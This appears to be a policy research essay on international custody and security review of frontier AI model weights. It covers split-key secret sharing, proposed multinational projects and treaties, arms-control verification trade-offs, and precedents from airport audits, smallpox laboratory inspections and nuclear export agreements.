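Forethought wants to divide the weights to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centers once AGI exists. The project would rely on conventional security, which the plan describes only as "very strong", to keep non-members from stealing the weights. MacAskill's draft treaty, in an appendix, is weaker than his plan because it omits both the division of the weights and the founders' separate vote. The United States would therefore need less than 15% of the votes beyond its own to release a model.

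The original Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, shows that such voting rules can work. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed another 12.5% for fourteen kinds of important decisions, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. For budgets, launches and a few other matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

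Intelsat is some evidence that the United States will accept limits on its control of a strategic technology if it keeps most of the votes. It offers little guidance on how to guard model weights, because members could not copy a satellite as they could copy weights. Intelsat also gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data, which would be reckless for a project that guards weights.

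### One building, or one more copy

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a fortified building instead of divided weights. All advanced AI work would take place in one facility with no connection to outside networks. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo strict background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison if they revealed secrets. The facility would be in a neutral country with good relations with both the United States and China, such as Singapore. The host country's police could still enter and take the weights, and the main deterrent would be fear of how the other members would react.

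Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. It is a poor example because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. The Americans had relied on the British to vet him, just as an international facility would have to rely on its members.

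Hausenloy and colleagues concede that including more countries may make the facility less secure. They suggest many states could join, but only a small, carefully selected group should do the most advanced research. Most members would then have to trust a facility they couldn't see into, much as people outside the United States have to trust American companies today.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, would have an agency obtain weights as part of its monitoring. The treaty is published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. For the mid-sized models that the treaty still allows, states would have to give the agency copies of the weights on request, including those saved during training and those of the final model. The agency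 would have to "maintain robust security practices" and keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts a later version of the agency under a council that would initially consist of the United States and China. The two would decide by consensus, and either could veto the agency's actions. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agency could still request model data at checkpoints and test new models, and would keep the detailed results secret by default.

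Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. A checkpoint held by the agency is also another working copy that could be stolen. Inspecting checkpoints at the developer's site would be safer, and MIRI suggests inspectors could review training data the same way.

Some proposed multinational projects would not restrict individual members. Belfield suggests that an allied project with good enough security could send complete weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, because running a model in several places can be faster and more efficient. Each member would then have a working copy within its borders. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers build a frontier model together, but lets the founders decide whether to license the model, run it centrally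 or publish it.

### How five states can share a key

*An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter edition of MacAskill's note, suggests dividing the weights by a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. The simplest way to apply it is to encrypt the weights and divide only the key, which is tiny. Each share can be as large as the secret itself, so dividing a terabyte of weights directly could require every member to store a terabyte. Every member could also keep a copy of the encrypted weights, which are useless without the key.

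*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduces the method with a puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, they would need 462, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method uses a curve instead. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a quadratic curve, so if a secret is hidden in a quadratic and each person holds one point on it, three people are needed to recover the secret.

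Suppose five states want any three of them to be able to recover a key, and the key is 7. (A real key is a number far too long to guess.) A trusted device picks two random numbers, here 3 and 1, and uses them to build the quadratic

q(x) = 7 + 3x + x²

The device then calculates q for each state's number and divides the result by 13. The remainder is that state's share. Any prime number larger than both the key and the number of states would work in place of 13.

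| State (x) | 7 + 3x + x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 13) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 17 | 4 |
| 3 | 25 | 12 |
| 4 | 35 | 9 |
| 5 | 47 | 8 |

The key is the value of the curve at x = 0, which no state receives. States 1, 2 and 3 can find it by taking three times the first share, subtracting three times the second and adding the third. This gives 33 − 12 + 12 = 33. The remainder when 33 is divided by 13 is 7, which is the key. Other groups of three use different multipliers but get the same key.

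Now suppose only states 1 and 2 pool their shares. They can calculate 33 − 12 = 21, which leaves 8, so they know the key is 8 plus state 3's share. But that share could be anything from 0 to 12. If it is 0, the key is 8; if it is 5, the key is 0; if it is 12, the key is 7. Each of the thirteen possible keys matches exactly one value of the missing share, and all are equally likely. The two states know no more about the key than someone with no shares, and a faster computer wouldn't help them.

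Three states can collude to recover the key without the other two finding out. If three refuse to cooperate, the other two can't open the file, and if those three destroy their shares, the key is permanently lost. However, even if two states lose their shares and a spy copies two of the remaining three, the three states that still hold shares can recover the key and the spy can't.

The states can also replace their shares without changing the key, by choosing new random numbers and keeping the 7. A spy who stole one share before the replacement and two after it can't combine the three. Replacing the shares also makes a departing member's share useless, as long as the other members destroy their old ones.

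A dishonest member is harder to handle. In *How to Share a Secret with Cheaters*, Tompa and Woll point out that Shamir's original scheme is not secure against cheating. In the example, state 3 could claim that its share is 0 instead of 12. The group would calculate a key of 8, which doesn't work, but state 3 could correct for its own lie and get the real key, 7. Tompa and Woll fix this with a small change to the scheme.

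Under MacAskill's rule of six founders out of nine, giving each founder one share would let six of them decrypt the weights without the United States, even though the voting rules don't let them release a model without American votes. Shamir suggests giving important members more shares, which would fix this. If the United States held four shares, the other founders held one each, and decryption required nine shares, the other eight founders couldn't decrypt the weights without the United States. The United States would in turn need five of them. It would probably insist on something like this.

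### What a divided key can't protect

A divided key protects weights only in storage. To run a model, a computer on some state's territory must hold the decrypted weights in its memory. Shamir's example was a machine that signs a company's checks. When three executives insert their cards, it rebuilds the signature key, signs the check and destroys the key. This takes a moment, but a model that serves customers runs all day, and its weights stay decrypted in memory while it runs.

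Forethought wants its project to sell access to its models, so decrypted weights would sit in the memory of working data centers, half of them in the United States. If the American government seized those data centers just after the project created AGI, as MacAskill fears, the model would probably already be running, so the government wouldn't need anyone else's share. The weights are also exposed during training, before there is a finished file to encrypt. The project would hire companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic to train the models, so their engineers would handle the weights before any founder received a share.

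The kill switches would matter more in this situation. They could stop the machines, but they couldn't destroy a copy already taken elsewhere. Forethought also thinks it plausible that the United States wouldn't accept them. The milder alternative is for each founder to own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy its share if it thought others were breaking the agreement, though this would leave the American chips running.

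Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to minimize its use of computers in non-member states or under foreign ownership, partly because a provider with physical access could tamper with the model. They think better hardware security might change this. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), even the most advanced protected hardware currently relies on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromises any one of them can expose the weights. The agenda proposes special hardware for guarding weights, which could also support custody arrangements between states.

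Until such hardware works, secret sharing is best suited to models that nobody is running, such as backups, retired models and those the members consider too dangerous to use.

### Fewer motives, more insiders

The best argument for joint custody is that it reduces the risk of one state dominating the others. National protection doesn't protect other countries if the government guarding the weights misuses the model. Under MacAskill's plan, the other founders would have a say before anyone released a model, and some technical means of enforcing it. MacAskill isn't sure the project is a good idea, and he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the note, partly because he now thinks AI may speed up its own development less dramatically than he had expected.

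Supporters also expect states to have less reason to steal a model they already benefit from. Countries outside the project that follow its rules would get cheap but restricted access to its models and a share of the equity. That may satisfy a country that mainly wants the economic benefits, but it is much less likely to satisfy China. Based on its population, China would receive only about 1% of the equity without paying, and its military would hardly be content with a restricted service that the United States could largely control. A seat on the governing council, as in MIRI's agreement, would give China more reason to protect the arrangement, but it would also bring Chinese officials closer to the secrets.

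Critics say that more members mean more insiders. Forethought itself lists this as a drawback compared with a purely American project, although it thinks government involvement could make the weights safer than they are with private companies. More members can make the stored key safer, since a spy would have to obtain shares from six governments instead of stealing the key from one place. But a spy who recruits one engineer with access to the running model may not need any shares, and a project spread over nine countries has more such engineers.

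A joint store would also be a more attractive target. MacAskill wants the project to use perhaps three to ten times as much computing power for training as anyone otherwise would, so its weights would probably be the most valuable in the world. However, a few sites are easier to defend than many. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping a model's weights in a few data centers because monitors have to account for every running copy. But if states pooled their best models before anyone had reached SL5, they could all lose their lead in a single theft.

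The last objection is that members could block an urgent use. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto "can paralyze the activities of the group". MacAskill's threshold avoids individual vetoes, but four founders could still keep a stored model locked when the others wanted to use it against a pandemic or a cyberattack. Intelsat dealt with deadlock by lowering its voting requirement after 60 days. A cryptographic threshold doesn't fall automatically, but the members could leave spare shares with a trustee, who would release them on day 61. The trustee would then be an attractive target for spies.

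## Whether outsiders can check security without weakening it

A team of security reviewers could also attract spies, because a useful review produces a list of weaknesses that a thief could exploit before the company fixes them.

Something like this may have happened to American chemical plants. They submitted security information to the government through an online tool run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and an intruder got into the tool for a few days in January 2024. That June, CISA (2024) warned the companies that the intruder might have had access to their vulnerability assessments and site security plans, although its investigation found no evidence that the intruder took any data. CISA is a national agency specializing in computer security, so keeping reviews national does not remove the risk.

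### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

Political scientists have studied the same problem in arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an agreement to limit weapons requires the inspected state to be open enough that the other side would probably catch it cheating. But if the state is too open, the other side may learn so much about its defenses that attacking becomes more attractive than keeping the agreement. When catching cheating requires more openness than the state can safely allow, no amount of inspection works.

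In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, agreements fail because inspectors checking for cheating also see other secrets kept in the same place. If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always agree on enough inspections to make cheating pointless.

Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors at certain sites. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office responsible for concealing the programs also handled his personal security. The United States was helping his opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

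The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed limiting access to one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The sensor does not fully explain the agreement, because the Soviet Union had also changed leaders between the two rounds of talks. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic changes of this kind can make arms control possible, sometimes with intensive verification.

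In one respect, the argument applies even more strongly to weight security. A missile inspector can do the job without studying the radar next door, but a security reviewer has to examine the same defenses the company needs to hide.

It applies less when a company invites the reviewers, because the company has little reason to deceive them and they can do useful work with less access than an arms inspector needs. Binding audits face a harsher trade-off than this kind of voluntary peer review. If a bad result could lead to the company losing its license or its country losing chip imports, the company has a reason to hide its faults, and the reviewers have to see more to find them.

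*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies and finds that states have hardly ever managed to limit those that look the same in civilian and military use and are widespread in both, such as drones and cyber weapons. It calls this combination a "dead zone". Frontier models seem to belong in it, which hurts the prospects for a treaty on what states may do with AI. However, a security review does not have to distinguish military from civilian use, so it faces only the problem that inspectors may see too much. States have reached agreements on warships and aircraft despite that problem, by limiting inspectors' access or relying on their own intelligence.

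### How much risk of a leak is too much

A simple model shows when a review does more harm than good. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose that thieves have a probability p0 of stealing a developer's weights if nobody reviews its security. If reviewers find weaknesses and the developer repairs them, the probability falls to pf. If the findings leak, it rises to pl. When the chance of a leak is q, the overall probability of theft after a review is

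(1 − q) × pf + q × pl

The review helps if this is lower than p0, which means that

q < (p0 − pf) / (pl − pf)

The top of the fraction is the risk that the review removes, and the bottom is the extra risk that a leak would create.

| | Weakly protected developer | Well-protected developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft without a review (p0) | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of theft after review and repair (pf) | 12% | 4% |
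| Chance of theft if the findings leak (pl) | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a leak below which the review helps | about 21% | about 2% |
| Chance of theft after a review with a 10% chance of a leak | 15.8% | 8.6% |

A review with a 10% chance of a leak is acceptable for the weakly protected developer but leaves the well-protected one worse off. The best-protected developers gain the least from a review because reviewers find less to fix, but a leak can still do great harm.

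Weakly protected developers have more to gain from a review but may not want one either. Between the world wars, Britain opposed arms inspections partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had. According to Coe and Vaynman, the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that France would stop trusting British promises of help. A government that knows its AI companies are badly protected has a similar reason to keep foreign reviewers out.

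The result depends heavily on how damaging a leak would be. A company with several independent layers of defense would lose less from a leaked report that exposed one of them. If a leak raised the well-protected developer's risk to only 15%, a review would help as long as the chance of a leak was below about 9%. Fixing faults before anyone writes them down would also make a leak less harmful.

The model's biggest omission is the value of reassuring others. If a government would accept five extra percentage points of theft risk in return for its allies' confidence that the weights are safe, the well-protected developer's limit rises from 2% to 13%. But the developer may still refuse, because it would lose its weights in a theft, while the reassurance mainly benefits governments and the public.

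The model also treats each developer separately, although an agency that kept all its reports in one place could lose them all in a single intrusion. It treats the chance of a leak as fixed, but reviewers with more access usually find more weaknesses and have more information to leak.

### Limiting what reviewers see

One way to reduce the risk is to control what inspectors see, which the Chemical Weapons Convention calls managed access. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can demand an inspection at short notice. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking for substances listed in the treaty. It can also limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. If it denies them full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address their concerns in another way.

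The inspectorate's employees sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. If one of them reveals a company's secrets, the organization is not liable under the treaty. A developer that lost its weights this way could hardly recover the cost from a former inspector. No member is known to have demanded one of these short-notice inspections, so the rules are untested in the most difficult cases.

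An AI company could hide customer data and staff names from reviewers without making the review less useful. Hiding details of its defenses is more likely to make it less useful. As on the IAEA's advisory missions, reviewers who don't see those details can confirm that a security measure exists but may miss a weakness in it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend similar practices from the business world. Companies considering a merger let "clean teams" study confidential data and keep those teams out of decisions where the data could create a conflict of interest. An AI company could have auditors work on its premises or on monitored devices. It could also divide the work so that no auditor sees everything, which limits the damage a dishonest one can do. Someone still has to put the findings together, because a thief may get in by combining two minor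 faults in different parts of the system.

Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks at a company and rely mostly on what it tells them. At the second, they spend months gathering their own evidence, at a cost of perhaps $1 million or more, and can detect basic failures of security controls but not long-running concealment. Only the highest level would be enough for someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity. Brundage and colleagues consider that level infeasible today, but think that verifying cooperation between the United States and China may require it.

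### A verdict without the findings

Auditors with security clearances from the host country could see much more and tell other countries only whether the company meets, for example, SL3. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar arrangement for arms control, in which a third party gets all the access it needs and reports only whether a state is complying. This removes the trade-off in principle, but both sides have to trust the monitor. The country receiving the verdict may suspect the monitor of bias, and the inspected country may fear that its adversary has infiltrated the monitor, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq.

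Nationally cleared auditors reduce the risk of infiltration but increase the risk of bias. China would have little more reason to believe an American auditor's verdict than a statement from the US government. It could learn somewhat more if it chose at random which controls the auditor tested, because the company couldn't prepare only its best ones. It would still have to trust the auditor to report the results honestly.

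Scher and colleagues take the opposite approach in their draft agreement on superintelligence. The agreement's technical body would pass everything it received or produced, including inspection results, unfiltered to the United States and China, which would each reach their own conclusions. This makes sense when each country's main fear is that the other is cheating, but in a review of weight security it would give each country's spies a description of the other's defenses.

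Even a verdict published without details can help thieves. If an agency announces that a company has failed to meet SL3, thieves learn which company to try first. The agency could delay the announcement until the company has fixed the problems, but a long silence after a review would also suggest that something was wrong.

### Proof without disclosure

Some researchers hope that technical evidence can partly replace trust in auditors. In hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about the software it is running, and an outsider can check the signature. A company could use this to show that the servers holding its weights run an approved version of its access software.

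A related technology, the trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a chip. It runs code that both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a system for confidential model evaluations on Nvidia chips that have these protected areas. Brundage and colleagues note that the tests so far involved only small systems that were not in production.

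Attestation is only as reliable as the chip. Anyone who extracts its signing key can sign false statements, and according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that achieving high physical security for verification hardware could take several years. Even a perfectly secure chip could attest only to the software it runs, not to whether an administrator was taking bribes. Gomes (2026) argues more broadly in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that hardware mechanisms do not themselves create institutional accountability.

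A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common example involves a color-blind man with a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. A friend who can see the colors tells him each time whether he swapped them. Someone guessing would get 20 answers in a row right less than once in a million attempts. The man becomes convinced that the balls are different, but he doesn't learn which is red.

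A company could in principle do something similar with its records. It would publish a hash of its access log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the log. It could then prove, without revealing names, that two people had approved every entry. But the proof would cover only what is in the log, so it would still be valid if an administrator copied the weights by a route that the company doesn't record. The proof also couldn't show that the company has no forgotten copies.

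Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, address the problem of incomplete records for data that travels over a network. Their design, published at the machine learning conference ICML, is meant to show another country that a data center is not secretly doing undeclared work. It has four main steps:

1. A gateway on every connection between the data center and the outside world makes hashes of the data passing through.
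2. The gateway also changes the timing of the data and certain technical labels attached to it, so that nobody can use them to hide a message.
3. The other country receives only the hashes. A passive splitter copies the light in the optical fiber, which lets the operator check that nothing else is being sent.
4. The operator keeps the original data. The other country later picks hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the other country.

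The two sides don't need a processor they both trust. Cankaya and colleagues consider this important because a survey they cite found that no single technique gives enough assurance that a highly capable adversary has not tampered with a chip.

If the operator misreports one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the data center handles. A company might use the same method to look for stolen weights in its outgoing traffic, since the weights wouldn't match the answers its model gave to customers. But if a thief limited the stolen data to one record in 100,000, the company would need about 320,000 checks for the same chance.

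Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone monitors the site to make sure all traffic goes through the gateway. The gateway would not detect an employee leaving with a hard drive. The operator would also have to store a full copy of the data center's traffic for as long as the agreement required, which would give spies something else to steal. Cankaya and colleagues expect that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

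Most verification technology still needs years of research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that physical inspections can often replace it in the meantime. Using inspections this way is reasonable for a treaty that limits training, but in a security review they create the exposure to outsiders that the technology was supposed to prevent.

### Reviewing the country instead of the company

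An agency could avoid seeing any company's defenses by reviewing only the national regulator, as in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme. A leaked report might embarrass the government, but a thief would learn little from it about where a company keeps its weights. Other governments would also learn little from the report about how well the company guards those weights.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests other ways to learn about a country's AI industry. The paper, presented at a conference on safe and ethical AI, examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses for state evaluation, its roughly annual assessment of whether a country is meeting its safeguards obligations. The IAEA compares what the state reports with what its own inspectors find and with other information, such as news reports. Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each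 tool and discusses three in detail:

- **A database of public information**, including news, research papers, patents and shipping data. Krawec rates this as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's own database collects new material twice a day, and analysts check it by hand.
- **Voluntary reporting** by developers, for example of incidents and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. Krawec gives this a medium rating because it depends on the companies' willingness.
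- **A confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data center**, which Krawec rates as having low feasibility because an international body would need the power to demand it.

These ratings are one researcher's judgment, and an agency would have to adapt the original tools because they serve safeguards, not security. A public database could record known breaches, court cases and companies' own admissions. If a regulator reported no problems while the companies it oversees kept appearing in the database, the agency would have good reason to ask questions. The database would add little risk of a leak, since its contents would already be public.

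The hardware inventory is more dangerous. It would help inspectors notice missing chips, but it would also list storage units and network equipment, which could help a thief find a route to the weights. An agency that only wanted to check weight security could do without it.

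## What compulsory outside review has achieved

Limiting what reviewers see takes money and effort, which is worthwhile only if outside review improves security. The IAEA's advisory missions provide little evidence of whether it does, because states choose whether to host them and the findings stay secret. In a few other fields, governments or companies must let outsiders review their security, and some of the results are public.

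Airports have the longest record of compulsory outside review. The World Health Organization (WHO) inspects the two laboratories that keep the smallpox virus, and the United States checks how foreign customers guard its nuclear material. Since August 2026, the European Union has had the power to make AI developers explain how they protect their models.

### Airports: two scores for every state

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, had airport security standards in Annex 17 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, long before the attacks of September 11, 2001. In October 2001, according to ICAO's *The Creation of the USAP*, its Assembly called for the agency to consider an audit program. The following February, a ministerial conference in Montreal backed "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized audits" of all member states. ICAO began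 the first audit under its Universal Security Audit Programme (USAP) that November. The same attacks did not persuade governments to accept compulsory reviews of how they guard plutonium.

Each state signs a memorandum with ICAO that sets the terms of its audits. Under ICAO's *USAP Principles*, every member must undergo these audits, but each government keeps the right to decide how to correct the faults that auditors find, so it doesn't have to follow their recommendations.

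ICAO's *The Audit Process* sets out the procedure. ICAO gives a state four to six months' notice, and the government sends back a questionnaire, checklists and copies of its rules. Auditors then usually visit one or more airports and discuss their preliminary findings with officials before leaving, although some audits cover only documents. The government receives a confidential report within 60 days and has another 60 days to submit a plan for correcting the faults.

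ICAO also gives each state two scores. One measures how well the government oversees aviation security, including whether it inspects airports and gets problems fixed. The other measures compliance with Annex 17 on matters such as passenger screening and access to restricted areas. At the end of 2024, the world averages were 72% for oversight and 71% for compliance (ICAO, 2025). Of the 188 states ICAO had audited, 87 scored above 75% on oversight.

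The weakest part of oversight was quality control, at 56%. This is the work of checking whether airports actually follow the national rules.

### A month to fix the worst faults

The full audit report goes only to the audited state and to ICAO staff who need it. Other member states see two charts of the scores on a secure website. A state may publish more about itself, and states with good results have a reason to. For example, the Oman CAA published a press release, *Oman Records Strong Performance in Aviation Security Compliance* (2025), about an audit that February.

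ICAO treats the most dangerous faults differently. It calls them significant security concerns, meaning that a government lets flights continue without effective protection in a critical area such as baggage screening, which creates an immediate risk. ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* explains what happens next:

1. The auditors tell the government about the suspected concern during the audit.
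2. If an ICAO committee confirms it, the government gets the details in writing within 15 days of the closing meeting.
3. The government then has at most 15 days to fix the fault or reduce the risk.
4. If it fails, ICAO tells all member states that the concern exists, without describing it.

ICAO's reviews show that a verdict can be shared without the findings behind it. A country has up to a month to fix a problem before anyone else is told. ICAO cannot fine a government or close an airport, but other countries can apply pressure because they decide whose planes may land. American law, for example, lets the government warn travelers about a poorly protected foreign airport and stop flights from it.

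The deadline seems to work, since states dealt with 17 suspected concerns from 2022 to 2024 before ICAO disclosed them. This is the best evidence from aviation that compulsory review gets particular faults fixed, though the figures come from ICAO and probably include many faults that were easy to fix. States were much slower with the faults that remained, resolving only four confirmed concerns in those three years. At the end of 2024, 24 concerns in 11 states were still open.

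An AI developer could delete a spare copy of its weights or remove an administrator's access within 15 days, but it could not build an isolated data center in that time. A similar rule for weights would need longer deadlines for major work, and the agency would have to decide what to tell other governments in the meantime.

### Has airport security improved?

ICAO audited 181 states in its first cycle, from 2002 to 2007, and made 172 follow-up visits. ICAO's *The First Cycle of USAP Audits and Follow-up Visits* reports that these visits showed significant improvement, although states still had much to do to comply fully with Annex 17. But ICAO made no follow-up visit to several states because they had sent no plan or had made too little progress, so the results leave out some of the worst performers and probably make the improvement look larger than it was.

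ICAO's *The Second Cycle of USAP Audits* acknowledges that the gains were also uneven, even between states in the same region. ICAO has since changed how it calculates compliance with Annex 17, so it cannot compare the latest scores with earlier ones. Even if it could, the comparison would not show how much of the change came from the audits, because governments had many other reasons to improve airport security after 2001.

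States also asked to postpone about 30% of the security audits planned for 2022 to 2024, often so late that ICAO could not prepare an audit elsewhere and had to cancel. Postponements were less common in ICAO's audits of aviation safety, which cover matters such as aircraft maintenance and pilot licensing. The safety program completed 97 activities in those years and had ten postponements, while the security program completed 114 and had 34. This may be because governments are more nervous about security reviews, but ICAO does not explain the difference.

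Even with the delays, compulsory programs have produced far more reviews than voluntary ones. ICAO carried out 84 security audits in three years, or 28 a year, about seven times the recent rate of the IAEA's voluntary missions. It had 143 certified auditors on its roster. In 2023 it audited both the United States and China.

The two leading AI powers have therefore accepted an international agency's judgment of their security in at least one field. Airport security is easier to open to outside review than weight security, because airports around the world use similar equipment and procedures, and travelers see some of them. China would gain much less from learning how Americans screen luggage than from learning how an American company stores its best model.

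### Smallpox: two laboratories in rival countries

Since the eradication of smallpox, only two laboratories have been authorized to store the virus: one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and one at VECTOR, a Russian state research center near Novosibirsk. These stores are a closer parallel to frontier AI than airports are, because two rival powers hold something that could do great harm worldwide if thieves copied or released it.

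In 2007 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, told WHO to inspect both laboratories every two years. The inspections cover biosafety (preventing accidental infection or release) and biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse). According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* (variola is the smallpox virus), WHO sends independent experts, usually after a laboratory has shut down and decontaminated for annual maintenance. This timing lets the experts enter areas that are hard to reach while staff are handling live virus, but they see less of the laboratory's normal work.

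The inspectors read documents, tour the facility, talk to staff and check progress since the last visit. They grade their findings by urgency. The Assembly also asked WHO to publish the reports after removing sensitive scientific and security details, so anyone can read an edited report on how Russia stores smallpox. By contrast, even other governments cannot read ICAO's report on Russian airport security.

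WHO's list of inspections shows how well it has kept to the two-year schedule:

| CDC inspection | Months since the last | VECTOR inspection | Months since the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | – | December 2009 | – |
| May 2012 | 38 | October 2012 | 34 |
| May 2015 | 36 | December 2014 | 26 |
| May 2017 | 24 | October 2016 | 22 |
| May 2019 | 24 | February 2019 | 28 |
| May 2022 | 36 | October 2023 | 56 |
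| May 2024 | 24 | November 2025 | 25 |
| May 2026 | 24 | | |

Five of the thirteen intervals lasted almost three years or longer. The longest was at VECTOR, which had no inspection for four years and eight months. The pandemic probably explains part of that gap, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have prolonged it, but WHO's list does not include reasons. Three of the five long intervals came before the pandemic.

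Publication can also be slow. WHO apparently did not publish its report on the May 2022 CDC inspection until 2024 (WHO, 2024). By then, the next inspection was either close or already over.

The published results are good. In its 2017 report on the CDC, WHO noted that the laboratory had resolved many earlier findings and reported no new problem that needed immediate correction. WHO also disclaimed any responsibility in the report. WHO (2026) again found nothing at the CDC that needed immediate correction, but asked for a plan to follow up on smaller matters. The 2017 report is decent evidence that laboratories fix what inspectors point out, because a later team checked, but it does not show how secure the laboratory would have been without inspections.

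Inspectors can also check only the places they know about. In July 2014, workers clearing a storage room on the US National Institutes of Health campus near Washington found six forgotten vials labeled as smallpox, apparently from the 1950s. The WHO team that visited Atlanta could not have found them. An agency that inspected only a company's declared storage could also miss a forgotten copy of the weights.

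### An inspection by an organization the host had left

The US withdrawal from WHO threatened the smallpox inspections. President Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, and the CDC was soon told to end all collaboration with WHO. Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025) reports that WHO was still trying to find out what this meant, and that a spokesman expected the next smallpox inspection in May 2026.

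The United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) on January 22, 2026. In a statement that day, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (CDC, 2026), the government accused WHO of failing to show that it was independent of its members' political influence. Three months later, WHO's inspectors were inspecting the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta, roughly on schedule.

Compulsory review has thus survived a serious break between the host and the agency at least once. But the United States lost influence over the arrangement. In a letter about the withdrawal published by the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026), senators noted that CDC staff had taken part in past inspections of the Russian stock and warned that the United States had lost its say in decisions about both laboratories.

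American specialists have therefore helped to inspect a Russian facility that guards the smallpox virus. An AI agency might cite this as a precedent for including a rival's experts on an inspection team. But the United States had little reason to steal Russia's virus because it already had the virus itself. A Chinese or American expert inspecting the other country's AI labs might see a model better than any at home.

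Laboratories that hold smallpox virus are under pressure to do well in inspections mainly because the World Health Assembly periodically discusses whether anyone should keep the virus. In 2024 it endorsed keeping it for research, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. A bad inspection doesn't lead to a fine, but a laboratory's record of dangerous faults would make that decision harder to defend. Other countries also pay attention to the inspection schedule. Members of WHO's Executive Board suggested that the secretariat ensure regular inspections, according to the official account quoted in People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*.

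### Nuclear exports: a guarantee without a right of entry

The United States has exported enriched uranium and other nuclear material for civilian use. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the buyers' governments have to guarantee in cooperation agreements that they will protect it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 27 agreements the country then had in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011).

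American teams visit foreign sites to check how well they protect US-supplied nuclear material. The teams assess the sites against INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, according to Sandia National Laboratories' slides *International Physical Security Department* (2015). They then make specific recommendations to the country's regulator and the licensed companies. The IAEA's advisory missions also use INFCIRC/225, but the American teams represent the supplier, which can refuse further exports.

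GAO found that this leverage had produced much less access than one might expect. It later testified that the agreements gave American officials no specific right to enter a site and evaluate its security. The responsible agencies were not systematically reviewing their partners' security either. GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring such access rights by law if the government could not negotiate them in future agreements.

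The agencies could not fully account for the U.S. nuclear material overseas. The agreements did not require systematic reports on where it was, and the United States had no policy of asking for them, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *GAO report on U.S. ability to account for its nuclear material overseas* (2011). GAO's public report summarized the full findings it had given in a classified report that June.

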